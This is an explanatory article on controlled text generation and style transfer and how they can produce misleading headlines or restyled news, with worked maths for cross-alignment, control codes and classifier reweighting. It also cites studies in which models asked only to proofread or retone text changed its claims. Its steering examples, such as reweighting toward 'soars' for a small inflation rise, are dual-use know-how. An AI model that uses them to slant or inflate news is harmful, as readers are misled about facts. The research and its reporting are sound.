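# Controlled text generation and style transfer as tools for misleading headlines and rewritten news

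## What are controlled text generation and style transfer?

Controlled text generation produces text with a specified attribute, such as a topic, sentiment, tone or political slant. Style transfer rewrites an existing text to change one attribute while keeping the rest of its content the same. Both are branches of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Most of their uses are harmless, such as keeping customer-service replies polite or putting medical descriptions in words a patient can follow. The same techniques can also produce a headline that the news story doesn't support, or rewrite a whole article in another outlet's style, which is called restyling.

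### Language models and their parts

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, given the tokens that come before it. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a whole text X, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product:

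P(X) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define controlled generation as the same product with a condition C added to every factor:

P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "New headache drug" a model gives "may" a probability of 0.10 and "slashes" a probability of 0.01. If C is a triumphant tone, those probabilities might become 0.01 and 0.15. If the model then picks "slashes", every later word has to follow from it. Neither formula has a term for truth. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment control, which aims for the intended emotional tone and need not put factual accuracy first.

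Today a user usually supplies the condition by typing it into the prompt. Earlier systems needed special machinery, and four of its terms are still in use. An encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called the sentence's latent representation. A decoder (or generator) is a network that turns such a list back into words. A classifier is a model that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative". *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) combined all four. Its system reserved one part of the latent representation for the attributes that the user sets, sentiment and tense, and left the other part for everything else about the sentence. A classifier scored whether each generated sentence had the requested attribute, and training adjusted the generator to raise that score. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to teach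 the system an attribute.

Style transfer, by contrast, starts with an existing text. One example in Mukherjee and Dušek's *Text Style Transfer* (2024) makes a sentence more formal, changing "The kid is freaking out" to "That child is distressed". The easiest way to train such a rewriter is on parallel data, pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two styles, such as lines of Shakespeare and their modern versions. These pairs are scarce, so much of the research uses non-parallel data, two collections in different styles whose sentences are not paired. The cross-aligned autoencoder in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) was trained this way on restaurant reviews, which come already sorted by star rating. Mukherjee and Dušek also list a collection of comments from the Facebook pages of 412 members of the US Congress, with each comment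 labelled by the member's party.

In this literature, "style" often means whatever label separates two sets of text. This usage is why sentiment and political slant count as styles, and it causes problems.

### Why style and content are hard to separate

In one example from Shen and colleagues, their system turns the review "consistently slow" into "consistently fast". This succeeds as sentiment transfer because the output is positive and grammatical and keeps the structure of the original. But it also makes a different claim about the restaurant. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review always changes the claim, because the judgement is most of what the review asserts.

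Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, illustrate the problem with treating sentiment as style using two sentences, "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy". Most readers would say these have the same style but different meanings, whereas a system that treats sentiment as style has to count them as the same meaning in different styles. They propose a stricter definition in which style must be "orthogonal" to meaning, so that any piece of information can be expressed in any style. Formality nearly meets this condition, but sentiment doesn't, because there is no positive way to assert that the candy is awful. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports a related objection, that changing sentiment while preserving meaning is contradictory if sentiment depends on what a text means. It also explains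 that researchers continued to work on sentiment transfer because large collections of labelled reviews exist and sentiment has such obvious markers that swapping a few words is often enough to change it.

According to Mukherjee and Dušek, when a system gets better at matching the target style, its scores for preserving content tend to fall, and vice versa.

Newer, larger models also have this weakness. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied one narrow piece of content, how certain a text sounds about its claim. They asked five language models to rewrite each of 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if reporting it in *The New York Times*. Another model compared every rewrite with its source and judged which sounded more certain. On a sample of pairs, its judgements matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did. Expressed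 certainty changed in 44% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on the model. Averaged over the five models, it rose in about 40% of rewrites and fell in about 25%.

The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%, but it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, so inflation is common but not universal. The journalists' own versions of these findings showed a change in 23.9% of cases, though the comparison is loose because the journalists had other material and aims. Explicit instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the average for news rewriting fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

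Even a request to proofread can change what a text claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' revisions of student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with the students' own revisions. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for such cars. A Claude Haiku model instructed to correct only the grammar wrote "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The prompts also contained an expert's comments on each essay, which may account for some of the rewriting but can hardly explain why the model reversed the student's comparison.

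A model instructed to change only the tone of a news story may therefore change its content too, so the rewrite can mislead readers even if nobody intended it to.

### One news item, five headlines

An invented article makes the possible distortions easier to compare. In it, researchers gave a new drug to 200 patients with frequent headaches. On average, the patients' headache days fell from 10 to 9 a month. The researchers say the difference may be due to chance.

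A faithful headline would be "Headache days dip in drug trial, but change may be chance". A misrepresenting headline is one that leads a reader to believe something the article does not support, and there are several ways to write one:

- False: "New drug halves headache days". The patients lost one headache day in ten.
- Exaggerated: "Breakthrough drug slashes headaches". The average did fall, but the wording inflates both the size of the fall and the confidence anyone should have in it.
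- Slanted: "Drug trial lets headache patients down". The headline contains no wrong figure. Its wording pushes the reader towards the verdict that the drug doesn't work, which the trial did not establish either.
- Misleading by omission: "Headache days fell from 10 to 9 a month in trial of new drug". Every word is accurate, and the reader still comes away thinking that the drug helped.

These types overlap, and only the false headline directly contradicts the article. Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, uses "misleading" only for headlines that distort, exaggerate or omit without stating an outright falsehood, and uses the broader term "misrepresenting" to include false ones too. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied a type somewhere between slant and omission, in which the headline stresses a secondary detail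 over the article's main point. A headline about how easy the patients found the pill to swallow would be an example. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) looks for misleading omissions in the headline and image together. A photograph of a beaming patient, for instance, would make the omission headline above more misleading.

People were writing misleading headlines long before language models could. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, examined 130 items from the health section of Google News in 2013 and 2014. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show, whatever the writer's motive. They found it in 58 of the headlines, or 45%. For example, the headline "Big breakthrough in cure for blindness" was about a study in rats.

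The missing caveat in the headache example also has close parallels. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases about medical trials and found that 13 (19%) failed to acknowledge a main result that was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The 19% figure understates how common the omission was, because in 34 of the 70 trials every main result was significant, so there was no such result to leave out. Much of the spin began with the scientists. When the conclusion of a paper's abstract contained spin, the press release nearly always did too.

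### Three tests that measure different things

A reader or a platform might ask three questions about a suspicious headline. Provenance detection tests whether a human or a machine wrote it, veracity detection tests whether its claims are true, and fidelity checking tests whether the article beneath supports it. People often conflate these as "fake news detection", but the answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others, as some variations on the headache story show.

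| Headline | Written by | True? | Supported by its article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Headache days dip in drug trial, but change may be chance" | a language model | yes | yes |
| "New drug halves headache days" | an editor | no | no |
| "Headache days fell from 10 to 9 a month in trial of new drug" | a language model | yes | no, the caveat is missing |
| "New drug halves headache days", above an article whose reporter misread the 9 as a 5 | an editor | no | yes |

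A perfect provenance detector would flag the model's faithful headline and let the editor's false one through. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) anticipated this problem in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, when automatic text completion was spreading. They argued that once honest writers use language models too, the label "machine-generated" may reveal nothing about whether a text deserves trust. Veracity detection would pass the headline that leaves out the caveat, because nothing in that headline is false. A fidelity checker would approve the misreported article's headline, because the headline and article contain the same mistake.

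Fidelity is also the only one of the three that cannot be checked from the headline alone. Wei and Wan (2017), in *Learning to Identify Ambiguous and Misleading News Headlines*, define a misleading headline as one whose meaning differs from that of the story, so a checker needs both. They distinguish it from an ambiguous headline, which withholds key information to make people click. "What happened when 200 headache patients tried this pill?" is ambiguous, but it asserts nothing that the article fails to support. Human judges don't always agree on whether a headline is misleading. Wei and Wan had students of Chinese label 2,924 news items, with at least three students per item, and discarded 316 because at least one student disagreed with the others on this question. This left the hardest cases out of the training data.

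### Counting a detector's mistakes

Two figures describe how well these tests perform. The true-positive rate is the share of target texts that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%.

Suppose a fidelity checker processes 100 headlines, 20 of which misrepresent their articles. It flags 15 of those 20, a true-positive rate of 75%, and 8 of the other 80, a false-positive rate of 10%. About a third of the 23 flagged headlines are therefore flagged wrongly, which an editor may find tolerable. But if the checker processes 1,000 headlines and still only 20 misrepresent their articles, the same rates lead it to flag 15 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so nearly nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

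## How does cross-alignment change style without paired examples?

Cross-alignment trains a rewriter by comparing whole collections of text, so no one has to supply the correct rewrite of any particular sentence. The rewriter turns sentences in style A into style B, and training adjusts it until its outputs, as a group, are hard to tell apart from real text in style B. It is trained the same way to turn style B into style A. When Shen and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, they first asked whether it could work in principle.

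### Two collections and no pairs

Their theory treats every sentence x as the product of two hidden causes, a style y and a content z. The two collections have different styles, y₁ and y₂, but the same distribution of content. From each collection a researcher can estimate how common every kind of sentence is in that style. Statisticians call these two estimates marginal distributions. A rewriter needs the joint distribution, which also records which sentence in one style corresponds to which sentence in the other:

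p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) p(x₁ | y₁, z) p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz

In words: take a content z, express it in both styles, and add up the results over all possible contents.

Without paired examples, the sentences in two styles often don't determine which sentence in one style corresponds to which in the other. Suppose half of the negative sentences read "awful soup" and half "awful service", while the positive ones split evenly between "great soup" and "great service". A rewriter that turns "awful soup" into "great soup" and "awful service" into "great service" reproduces the positive collection exactly, but so does one that swaps the topics, turning "awful soup" into "great service" and "awful service" into "great soup". Irregular data help rule out such errors. If soup made up 70% of both collections, the second rewriter would produce too many sentences about service, and comparing its output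 with the real positive sentences would reveal the mismatch.

Shen and colleagues state that recovering the joint distribution requires, at a minimum, that any two different styles produce different distributions of sentences. If two styles produced the same distribution, nobody could tell which style a collection of sentences came from.

The paper's first example breaks this condition. The content z is a point drawn from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve), which in two dimensions looks like a round cloud, densest in the middle. A style is a transformation x = Az + b + ε, where the matrix A can rotate or stretch the cloud, b shifts it and ε is a little noise. If A is a pure rotation and b is zero, the cloud looks the same afterwards, because its covariance, the matrix that describes its shape, goes from I to AIAᵀ, which equals I. An observer who sees only the two clouds therefore cannot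 work out the angle of rotation.

A mixture of Gaussians, meaning several overlapping clouds, can remove the ambiguity. A quarter turn is easy to see if one cloud is long and thin. Shen and colleagues argue that two components with different covariances are enough to make every invertible transformation of this kind recoverable. Two styles A and A′ can be confused only if AΣₖAᵀ = A′ΣₖA′ᵀ for the covariance Σₖ of every component. Many matrices satisfy this equation for one component, but each additional component rules some of them out.

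The proof overlooks symmetric mixtures. If all the clouds are centred at zero, A and −A produce identical data whatever the clouds' shapes, so the result needs a further condition. The proof also covers only affine styles, which a matrix and a shift can express, whereas a neural network can learn far more complicated transformations. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ, the mirror map x → 2μ − x leaves the distribution unchanged. A system that mirrors its input before applying the right transformation therefore matches the target population just as well as one that skips the mirroring. According to earlier work they cite, such maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. In image translation, a handwritten 2 can therefore come out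 as a printed 9.

Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single correct pair can resolve the ambiguity if each input feature influences the output features in a suitably sparse pattern. Their theorem concerns continuous data such as images, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for sentences. But the soup example has the same ambiguity, and the 2017 method uses no pairs.

Shen and colleagues' other theoretical example is closer to language. It treats each style as a vocabulary, and the task is to match the words in one vocabulary to those in the other. A table M₁ records how often each word follows each other word in the first collection, and M₂ does the same for the second. The solver looks for the reordering P of the words that minimises the difference between the tables, ‖PᵀM₁P − M₂‖². In general this is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels,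 which is known to be difficult. It is easier with real language because many words have a distinctive pattern of neighbours. Shen and colleagues conclude from both examples that the content z should carry most of a sentence's complexity and the style y should have a fairly simple effect.

### Encoder, generator and the copying problem

The model has an encoder and a generator. Both are recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a hidden state, a list of numbers, at each word. The encoder, E(x, y), starts from the style label y and reads the sentence x. Its last hidden state, z, is meant to hold only the content. The generator, G(y, z), starts from a style label and z and produces a sentence. To rewrite a sentence x₁ from style 1 into style 2, the system encodes it with the label y₁ and generates with the label y₂, which gives G(y₂, E(x₁, y₁)).

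Training begins with reconstruction. The generator has to reproduce each sentence from its own style label and its z, and the loss is large when it assigns the original words a low probability:

L_rec = −log p(x₁ | y₁, E(x₁, y₁)) − log p(x₂ | y₂, E(x₂, y₂))

Each term is an average over the sentences in its collection. Reconstruction alone is not enough to change style. In *Language Style Transfer*, the slides for a talk on the method, Shen gives the example "excellent chinese food and superb service", which comes out unchanged when the label is switched to negative. This can happen because the encoder can put positive sentences in one region of the latent space and negative ones in another. The style is then still present in z, so the generator can reach zero reconstruction loss without using y.

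A variational autoencoder, a standard model at the time, would handle this by pulling both groups of representations towards one standard Gaussian. Shen and colleagues rejected this approach because, under their theory, a simple, round content distribution is the worst kind for recovering a transfer, and because pulling the representations towards it removes detail from z.

Their first alternative, the aligned autoencoder, makes the two groups of representations match each other instead. It adds a discriminator D, a small classifier that estimates from z which collection a sentence came from:

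L_adv = −log D(E(x₁, y₁)) − log(1 − D(E(x₂, y₂)))

The discriminator's updates lower this loss, and the encoder's updates raise it. The full objective is a contest between them, with λ setting the weight of the second term:

min over E, G; max over D: L_rec − λL_adv

This version works poorly. A sentiment classifier judged that only 48.3% of its rewrites had the intended sentiment, and Shen's slides show that it left "i would n't bother" unchanged. Shen attributes the poor results to small mismatches that remain between the two groups of z and grow with each word the generator adds, until the sentence ends up far from the target style.

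A discriminator may also fail to detect style that is still in the representations. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested a related model with the same kind of adversarial training. At one setting, its discriminator finished with 52.75% accuracy on sentiment, barely above chance. But when they trained a new classifier of the same design on those representations, it recovered the sentiment with 86.1% accuracy.

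### Moving the comparison to the output

The cross-aligned autoencoder uses two discriminators to compare rewritten sentences with real ones. D₁ separates real style-1 sentences from style-2 sentences that the model has rewritten into style 1, and D₂ does the same for style 2.

Training the generator against the discriminator is difficult with text. Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each of the network's internal weights would change the loss. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the chosen word as it was or replaces it with a different one, so no useful gradient can pass back through that choice from the discriminator to the generator.

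Shen and colleagues combine two techniques to get around this. The first is a soft word distribution. At each step the generator scores every word in its vocabulary, and instead of picking one word it passes on the whole set of probabilities, softmax(v/γ), where v is the list of scores and γ is a temperature. If "fast" scores 2 and "good" scores 1, with no other candidates, they get 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. The paper sets γ to 0.001, which gives "fast" practically all of the probability. The next input is then very close to a real word, but the calculation that produced it is still continuous.

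The other technique comes from *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016). A recurrent generator normally learns by teacher forcing, in which each step receives the true previous word from a training sentence. When it generates freely, each step receives the network's own previous output, so errors accumulate. *Professor Forcing* trains a discriminator to identify the mode from the network's hidden states, and trains the generator to make those states similar in both modes. Hidden states are continuous, so gradients can flow through them.

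Cross-alignment uses this to compare styles. The discriminator D₁ receives a sequence of hidden states, either from a real style-1 sentence under teacher forcing or from a style-2 sentence being rewritten in style 1, where the decoder is fed its own soft outputs. Because D₁ covers the whole sequence, it can penalise a sentence that starts well and then drifts. The aligned autoencoder in effect compares only the first state in each sequence.

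### One sentence through a training step

This example uses the review "consistently slow" again, with style 1 as negative and style 2 as positive. Each training step uses a small batch from both collections, but one sentence is enough to show the calculation. The probabilities are invented.

1. The encoder turns "consistently slow" and the label "negative" into z.
2. The generator starts from "negative" and z, and receives the true words one at a time. If it gives "consistently" a probability of 0.5 and "slow" a probability of 0.2, the reconstruction loss is −log(0.5 × 0.2), or about 2.3 (using natural logarithms and ignoring punctuation).
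3. The generator starts again from "positive" and the same z. It now runs on its own soft outputs, which might come close to "consistently fast". The system keeps the hidden states from this run.
4. D₂ scores those hidden states alongside the states from a real positive sentence. Suppose it gives the real one a 0.9 probability of being real and the rewritten one 0.2. Its loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.33.
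5. The discriminators' weights move in the direction that lowers this loss. The encoder's and generator's weights move to lower L_rec − λ(L_adv₁ + L_adv₂), where the two adversarial losses belong to D₁ and D₂ and λ is 1. If D₂ eventually gives every sentence 0.5, its loss has risen to about 1.39 and it can no longer separate the two groups.

A positive sentence goes through the same steps in the opposite direction, and training repeats them until the losses settle.

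This objective never compares "consistently fast" with "consistently slow". Training does encourage the model somewhat to preserve content, since the z behind the rewrite must also be good enough to reconstruct the original. But if "consistently slow" were rewritten as a sentence praising the pizza, D₂ would not penalise it as long as the rewrites as a group resembled real positive reviews.

### Results on restaurant reviews

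The main experiment used customer reviews of businesses from Yelp. Shen and colleagues treated reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of its review. They admit that this oversimplifies, because a good review contains neutral sentences too. To limit the problem, they dropped reviews longer than ten sentences. They also dropped sentences longer than 15 words. The remaining data had 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

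A separate classifier, 97.4% accurate on real sentences, was used to check whether the rewrites had the intended sentiment. The success rate was 23.2% for the variational autoencoder, 48.3% for the aligned version and 78.4% for the cross-aligned version. The system of Hu and colleagues, which is guided directly by a sentiment classifier during training, scored 83.5%. Human judges then assessed the last two systems on 500 test sentences, excluding 37 that they considered neutral.

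| | Hu and colleagues | Cross-aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sentiment, by classifier | 83.5% | 78.4% |
| Intended sentiment, by human judges | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Fluency, from 1 to 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Same meaning with opposite sentiment, by human judges | 41.0% | 41.5% |

Shen and colleagues call their model better only in the last row. The gap there is half a percentage point, or about two of the 463 sentences, so a tie is a fairer description. The cross-aligned model caught up despite being worse at sentiment and fluency, which Shen and colleagues explain by saying that it stayed closer to the source, while its rival often produced an entirely new sentence.

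A later evaluation was much less favourable. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers rate rewrites of 400 Yelp sentences for grammar, preserved content and sentiment. A rewrite succeeded only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three. The cross-aligned model succeeded on 14%, and human rewriters on 75%. The 14% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 41.5%, because raters answered different questions and, as Li and colleagues warn, workers judge each output relative to the others shown with it. But in the same test, a crude baseline that only looked up an existing sentence with the desired sentiment and similar content succeeded on 25%.

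The comparison also shows that the automatic score was of little use on its own. In Li and colleagues' test, a classifier found the intended sentiment in 73.7% of the cross-aligned model's outputs. One of the model's failures turned "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service" into "we went down and we were a good, friendly food".

### Ciphers and scrambled sentences

There is no single correct way to rewrite a sentence with a different sentiment, so Shen and colleagues added two tasks that each have one correct answer. In the first, they replaced words in 200,000 review sentences with code words, using the same code for a word each time, and trained the model on these and a different 200,000 sentences in plain English. In the second, the model had to restore the word order of shuffled sentences, using one collection of shuffled sentences and another of ordinary ones. They scored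 the results with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an output shares with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Cipher, 20% of vocabulary replaced | Cipher, 60% | Cipher, 100% | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the input unchanged | 56.4 | 6.3 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Match words by frequency | 74.3 | 17.8 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Variational autoencoder | 79.8 | 44.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
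| Aligned autoencoder | 81.0 | 50.7 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 83.8 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 |
| Translation system trained on pairs | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 64.6 |

This is the best evidence for the method. With every word in code, frequency matching recovers almost nothing and the cross-aligned model recovers a good deal, without having seen one sentence in both forms. A score of 26.1 on word order is modest, but the other unpaired methods did no better than leaving the sentence scrambled. (BLEU also penalises some perfectly good answers here, such as "ice cream and daily specials" for "daily specials and ice cream".)

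The ciphers were, however, an easier problem than sentiment. Both sides came from the same pool of reviews, so the assumption of equal content was guaranteed to hold, and every code word had exactly one right answer. Happy and unhappy customers, by contrast, may write about different things. Li and colleagues noticed this in Amazon reviews, where some kinds of product attract mostly praise and others mostly complaints. Content also limits which words can express a style. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Yan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tasty", which praises food, and "thrilling", which praises films, and presents a model that accounts for how style depends on content.

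Shen's slides list rewriting CNN as Fox News as a goal for future work. News outlets differ in which stories they choose as well as in how they tell them. Training a model to match two outlets' output as populations would therefore reward changing what a story is about along with its tone.

### What happens to the claims

The paper's own sample outputs show how much can change in a rewrite.

| Source | Cross-aligned rewrite |
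|---|---|
| "i love the ladies here!" | "i hate the doctor here!" |
| "my appetizer was also very good and unique." | "my appetizer was also very cold and not fresh whatsoever." |
| "my goodness it was so gross." | "my goodness was so awesome." |
| "came here with my wife and her grandmother!" | "came here with my wife and her son." |

The task requires turning love into hate, but the rewrites also make changes it doesn't require. One replaces the ladies with a doctor. Another gives the appetizer a temperature, which the original never mentioned and which a reader could take as a factual complaint. In the third rewrite, the subject changes from the food to the writer's goodness. The last is hardly negative, but it replaces a grandmother with a son. Shen's slides give another example, in which "mediocre dim sum if you 're from southern california" became "good dim sum if you have korean friends".

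These errors are expected given the objective. Li and colleagues observed that the cross-aligned model tends to produce a common sentence with the right sentiment but only a weak connection to the source. Common sentences are a safe way to resemble a population. *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) reports that both Shen's and Hu's models change meaning, as when "the menudo here is perfect" becomes "the terrible here is awkward". The word "menudo", the name of a Mexican soup, carries no sentiment, and replacing it with "terrible" makes the sentence more negative but removes its subject.

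A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper objected to treating sentiment as a style (NIPS, 2017) before Tikhonov and Yamshchikov did. For restaurant reviews, the objection is mostly about definitions. But changing "the trial failed" to "the trial succeeded" in a news sentence makes the report false, however well the rest of the sentence is preserved.

### What replaced it

Researchers soon found that they could often do without a latent space. *Rethinking Text Attribute Transfer* (2019) found that many sentiment systems only swapped strongly loaded words, such as "rude" for "good". Li and colleagues had already built a method on this pattern. It deletes phrases that are much more frequent in one collection than in the other, and a network fills the gap using a similar sentence in the target style. From "the chicken was delicious" it deletes "delicious", and the remaining words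 make "bland" a more likely replacement than "rude". Their best version succeeded on 29% of Yelp sentences, double the cross-aligned model's rate. The method is limited because many styles do not depend on a few removable phrases.

Another line of work added the comparison with the source that cross-alignment lacked. Subramanian and colleagues had a model rewrite a sentence in the other style, then trained it to recover the original from the rewrite, which is hard if the rewrite has lost a detail such as the soup. In *NAST*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared several generations of models on Yelp, scoring content by BLEU against human rewrites. The cross-aligned model scored 17.9 with 74.0% sentiment accuracy, while one model trained to recover the original scored 48.6 with 90.4%. They found that such models still replaced parts of the source with irrelevant words that carried strong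 sentiment.

Large language models then made it possible to change a text's style without training a model for the task. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked GPT-3.5 to change the sentiment of English sentences. Human judges rated 50 of its outputs at 4.66 out of 5 for sentiment, 4.96 for content and 4.92 for fluency. An earlier specialised model scored 4.22, 4.94 and 4.60, so GPT-3.5 improved mainly on sentiment and fluency.

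Cross-alignment was designed to work without paired examples, but artificial pairs can now be made easily from unpaired text. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) machine-translates sentences in the desired style into Chinese or German and back, which makes the style plainer and mostly keeps the content. It then trains a language model on the plain sentences and their originals to turn plain text into styled text. In four styles, including formal English and Shakespeare's, this worked better than giving a model a few examples in its prompt.

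Sentiment has remained a standard test. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) rewrites Yelp reviews to five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its fine-tuned model missed the requested level by 0.22 of a star on average, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the sentiment can still change the claim, and high scores can hide this. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' examples, which counts as a success under the task's rules, GPT-3.5 rewrote a complaint that someone called Matt "wasn't that cool and not that helpful" to say that he was "really cool, and very helpful".

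## How are language models steered towards a chosen style or slant?

A language model can take on a style during training, while it picks each word, or in response to an instruction. Some of these methods need text already labelled for the style, some need access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the last needs only a prompt.

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
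| Train a generator with an attribute code | A little labelled text, a lot of unlabelled text, and a model trained from scratch |
| Train a model with control codes | A huge collection of text from known sources, and a model trained from scratch |
| Reweight each next word with a classifier | Labelled text or a word list, and usually just the model's next-word probabilities |
| Fine-tune, or train with a style reward | Examples of the style or a program that scores it, and the weights |
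| Steer internal activations | Examples of the style, and the weights |
| Give an instruction | A prompt |

Instructions have replaced most other methods of steering language models in everyday use. The older methods are still worth understanding because they show the calculation behind a change of style and still work on models that anyone can download.

### Building the attribute into the model

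The 2017 system of Hu and colleagues is a variational autoencoder that splits the latent representation into an attribute code c, which the user sets, and a free code z. Training minimises the sum of three penalties, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the weights of the last two:

L = L_VAE + λ₁L_c + λ₂L_z

L_VAE is large when the system reproduces real sentences badly, and it also keeps z close to a standard Gaussian, so that a randomly drawn z gives a plausible sentence. L_c is large when a discriminator (here a sentiment classifier) cannot recover the requested c from a generated sentence. L_z is large when the encoder cannot recover the free code z from that sentence. This last penalty is meant to stop a change of sentiment from changing everything else. Switching c turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." with the penalty, but turned "the acting is bad." into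 "the movie is so much fun." without it.

Hu and colleagues tested how the number of labels affected control by generating 30,000 sentences with each version of the system and checking their sentiment with a separate classifier. The sentiment was right in 85.1% of sentences from the version that used 2,837 labelled examples, 70.7% with 250 examples, and 70.1% with only a list of 2,700 positive and negative words. But the sentences were at most 15 words long, and some were nonsense, such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part".

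This design needs a new discriminator for every attribute. In *Control, Generate, Augment*, Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020) used a single discriminator for sentiment, tense and grammatical number. In automatic checks on restaurant reviews, each requested attribute appeared in 91% to 97% of the outputs. Two people read 120 of the sentences and found all three attributes in 97 of them, but judged only 79 to be grammatical, complete and coherent.

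Control codes avoid hand labelling by using the source of a text as its label. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or a set of product reviews, so the condition C is the first token. Given the words "A knife", the model produces a story with screaming in it when the code is for a horror forum, and "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" when the code is for reviews.

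Some of the training documents also began with their web address, which often contains an outlet, a section, a date and a few words of the headline. Users can therefore invent an address and get an article to match. A made-up CNN address ending in "star-spotted" led to a report about astronomy, whereas the same words in an address from the entertainment site ETonline led to a celebrity sighting in Manhattan. (Grover, a system from the same year, used similar fields to generate whole news articles.)

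The model reproduced the outlets' style much better than the facts. One invented CNN web address, dated 2018, produced a story saying that Donald Trump had faced criticism in Britain over "his decision to leave the European Union". Another, dated September 2007, produced a story in which George W. Bush met Tony Blair at Downing Street, although Gordon Brown had replaced Blair that June. Keskar and colleagues say that the model does not distinguish true associations from false ones. Their method is also inflexible because developers have to choose the codes before training, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

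### Reweighting each next word

A third group of methods leaves the language model as it is and adjusts its probabilities while it writes. The adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the text so far, w a candidate for the next word and a the attribute:

p(w | t, a) = p(w | t) × p(a | t, w) / p(a | t)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can be left out until the end:

p(w | t, a) ∝ p(w | t) × p(a | t, w)

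The ordinary language model supplies the first factor. A classifier supplies the second, the probability that the text will have the attribute if it continues with w. Suppose a headline begins with "Inflation" and the attribute is sensationalism. With invented numbers, and only three possible continuations, the calculation goes like this:

| Continuation | Language model | Classifier | Product | Product ÷ 0.155 |
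|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rises" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.387 |
| "edges up" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| "soars" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.516 |

The products add up to 0.155, and dividing each one by this total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. "Soars" goes from the least likely continuation to the most likely, with a probability of about 0.52. The classifier has no access to the inflation figures. If the prompt contains an article about a tiny rise, a good language model will already give "soars" a low probability, but a strong enough classifier can override that low probability.

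The total is the share of this model's ordinary headlines that would be sensationalist, if the classifier is right. A user could therefore skip the reweighting, generate headlines freely and keep the first one that passes, which would take six or seven attempts on average. For rare attributes, this would take too many attempts to be practical.

The first well-known system of this kind for large models was PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). Before each word, it calculates which small changes to the language model's internal activations would raise the attribute score and shifts the activations that way, typically three to ten times, instead of multiplying the two factors directly. A second term keeps the output close to what the unmodified model would have written. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of words on a topic, and the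 user can adjust the strength of the steering. Given only the words "The country" and a negative sentiment setting, PPLM wrote a news item alleging that a prison system makes prisoners use "a trash dump, rather than a toilet".

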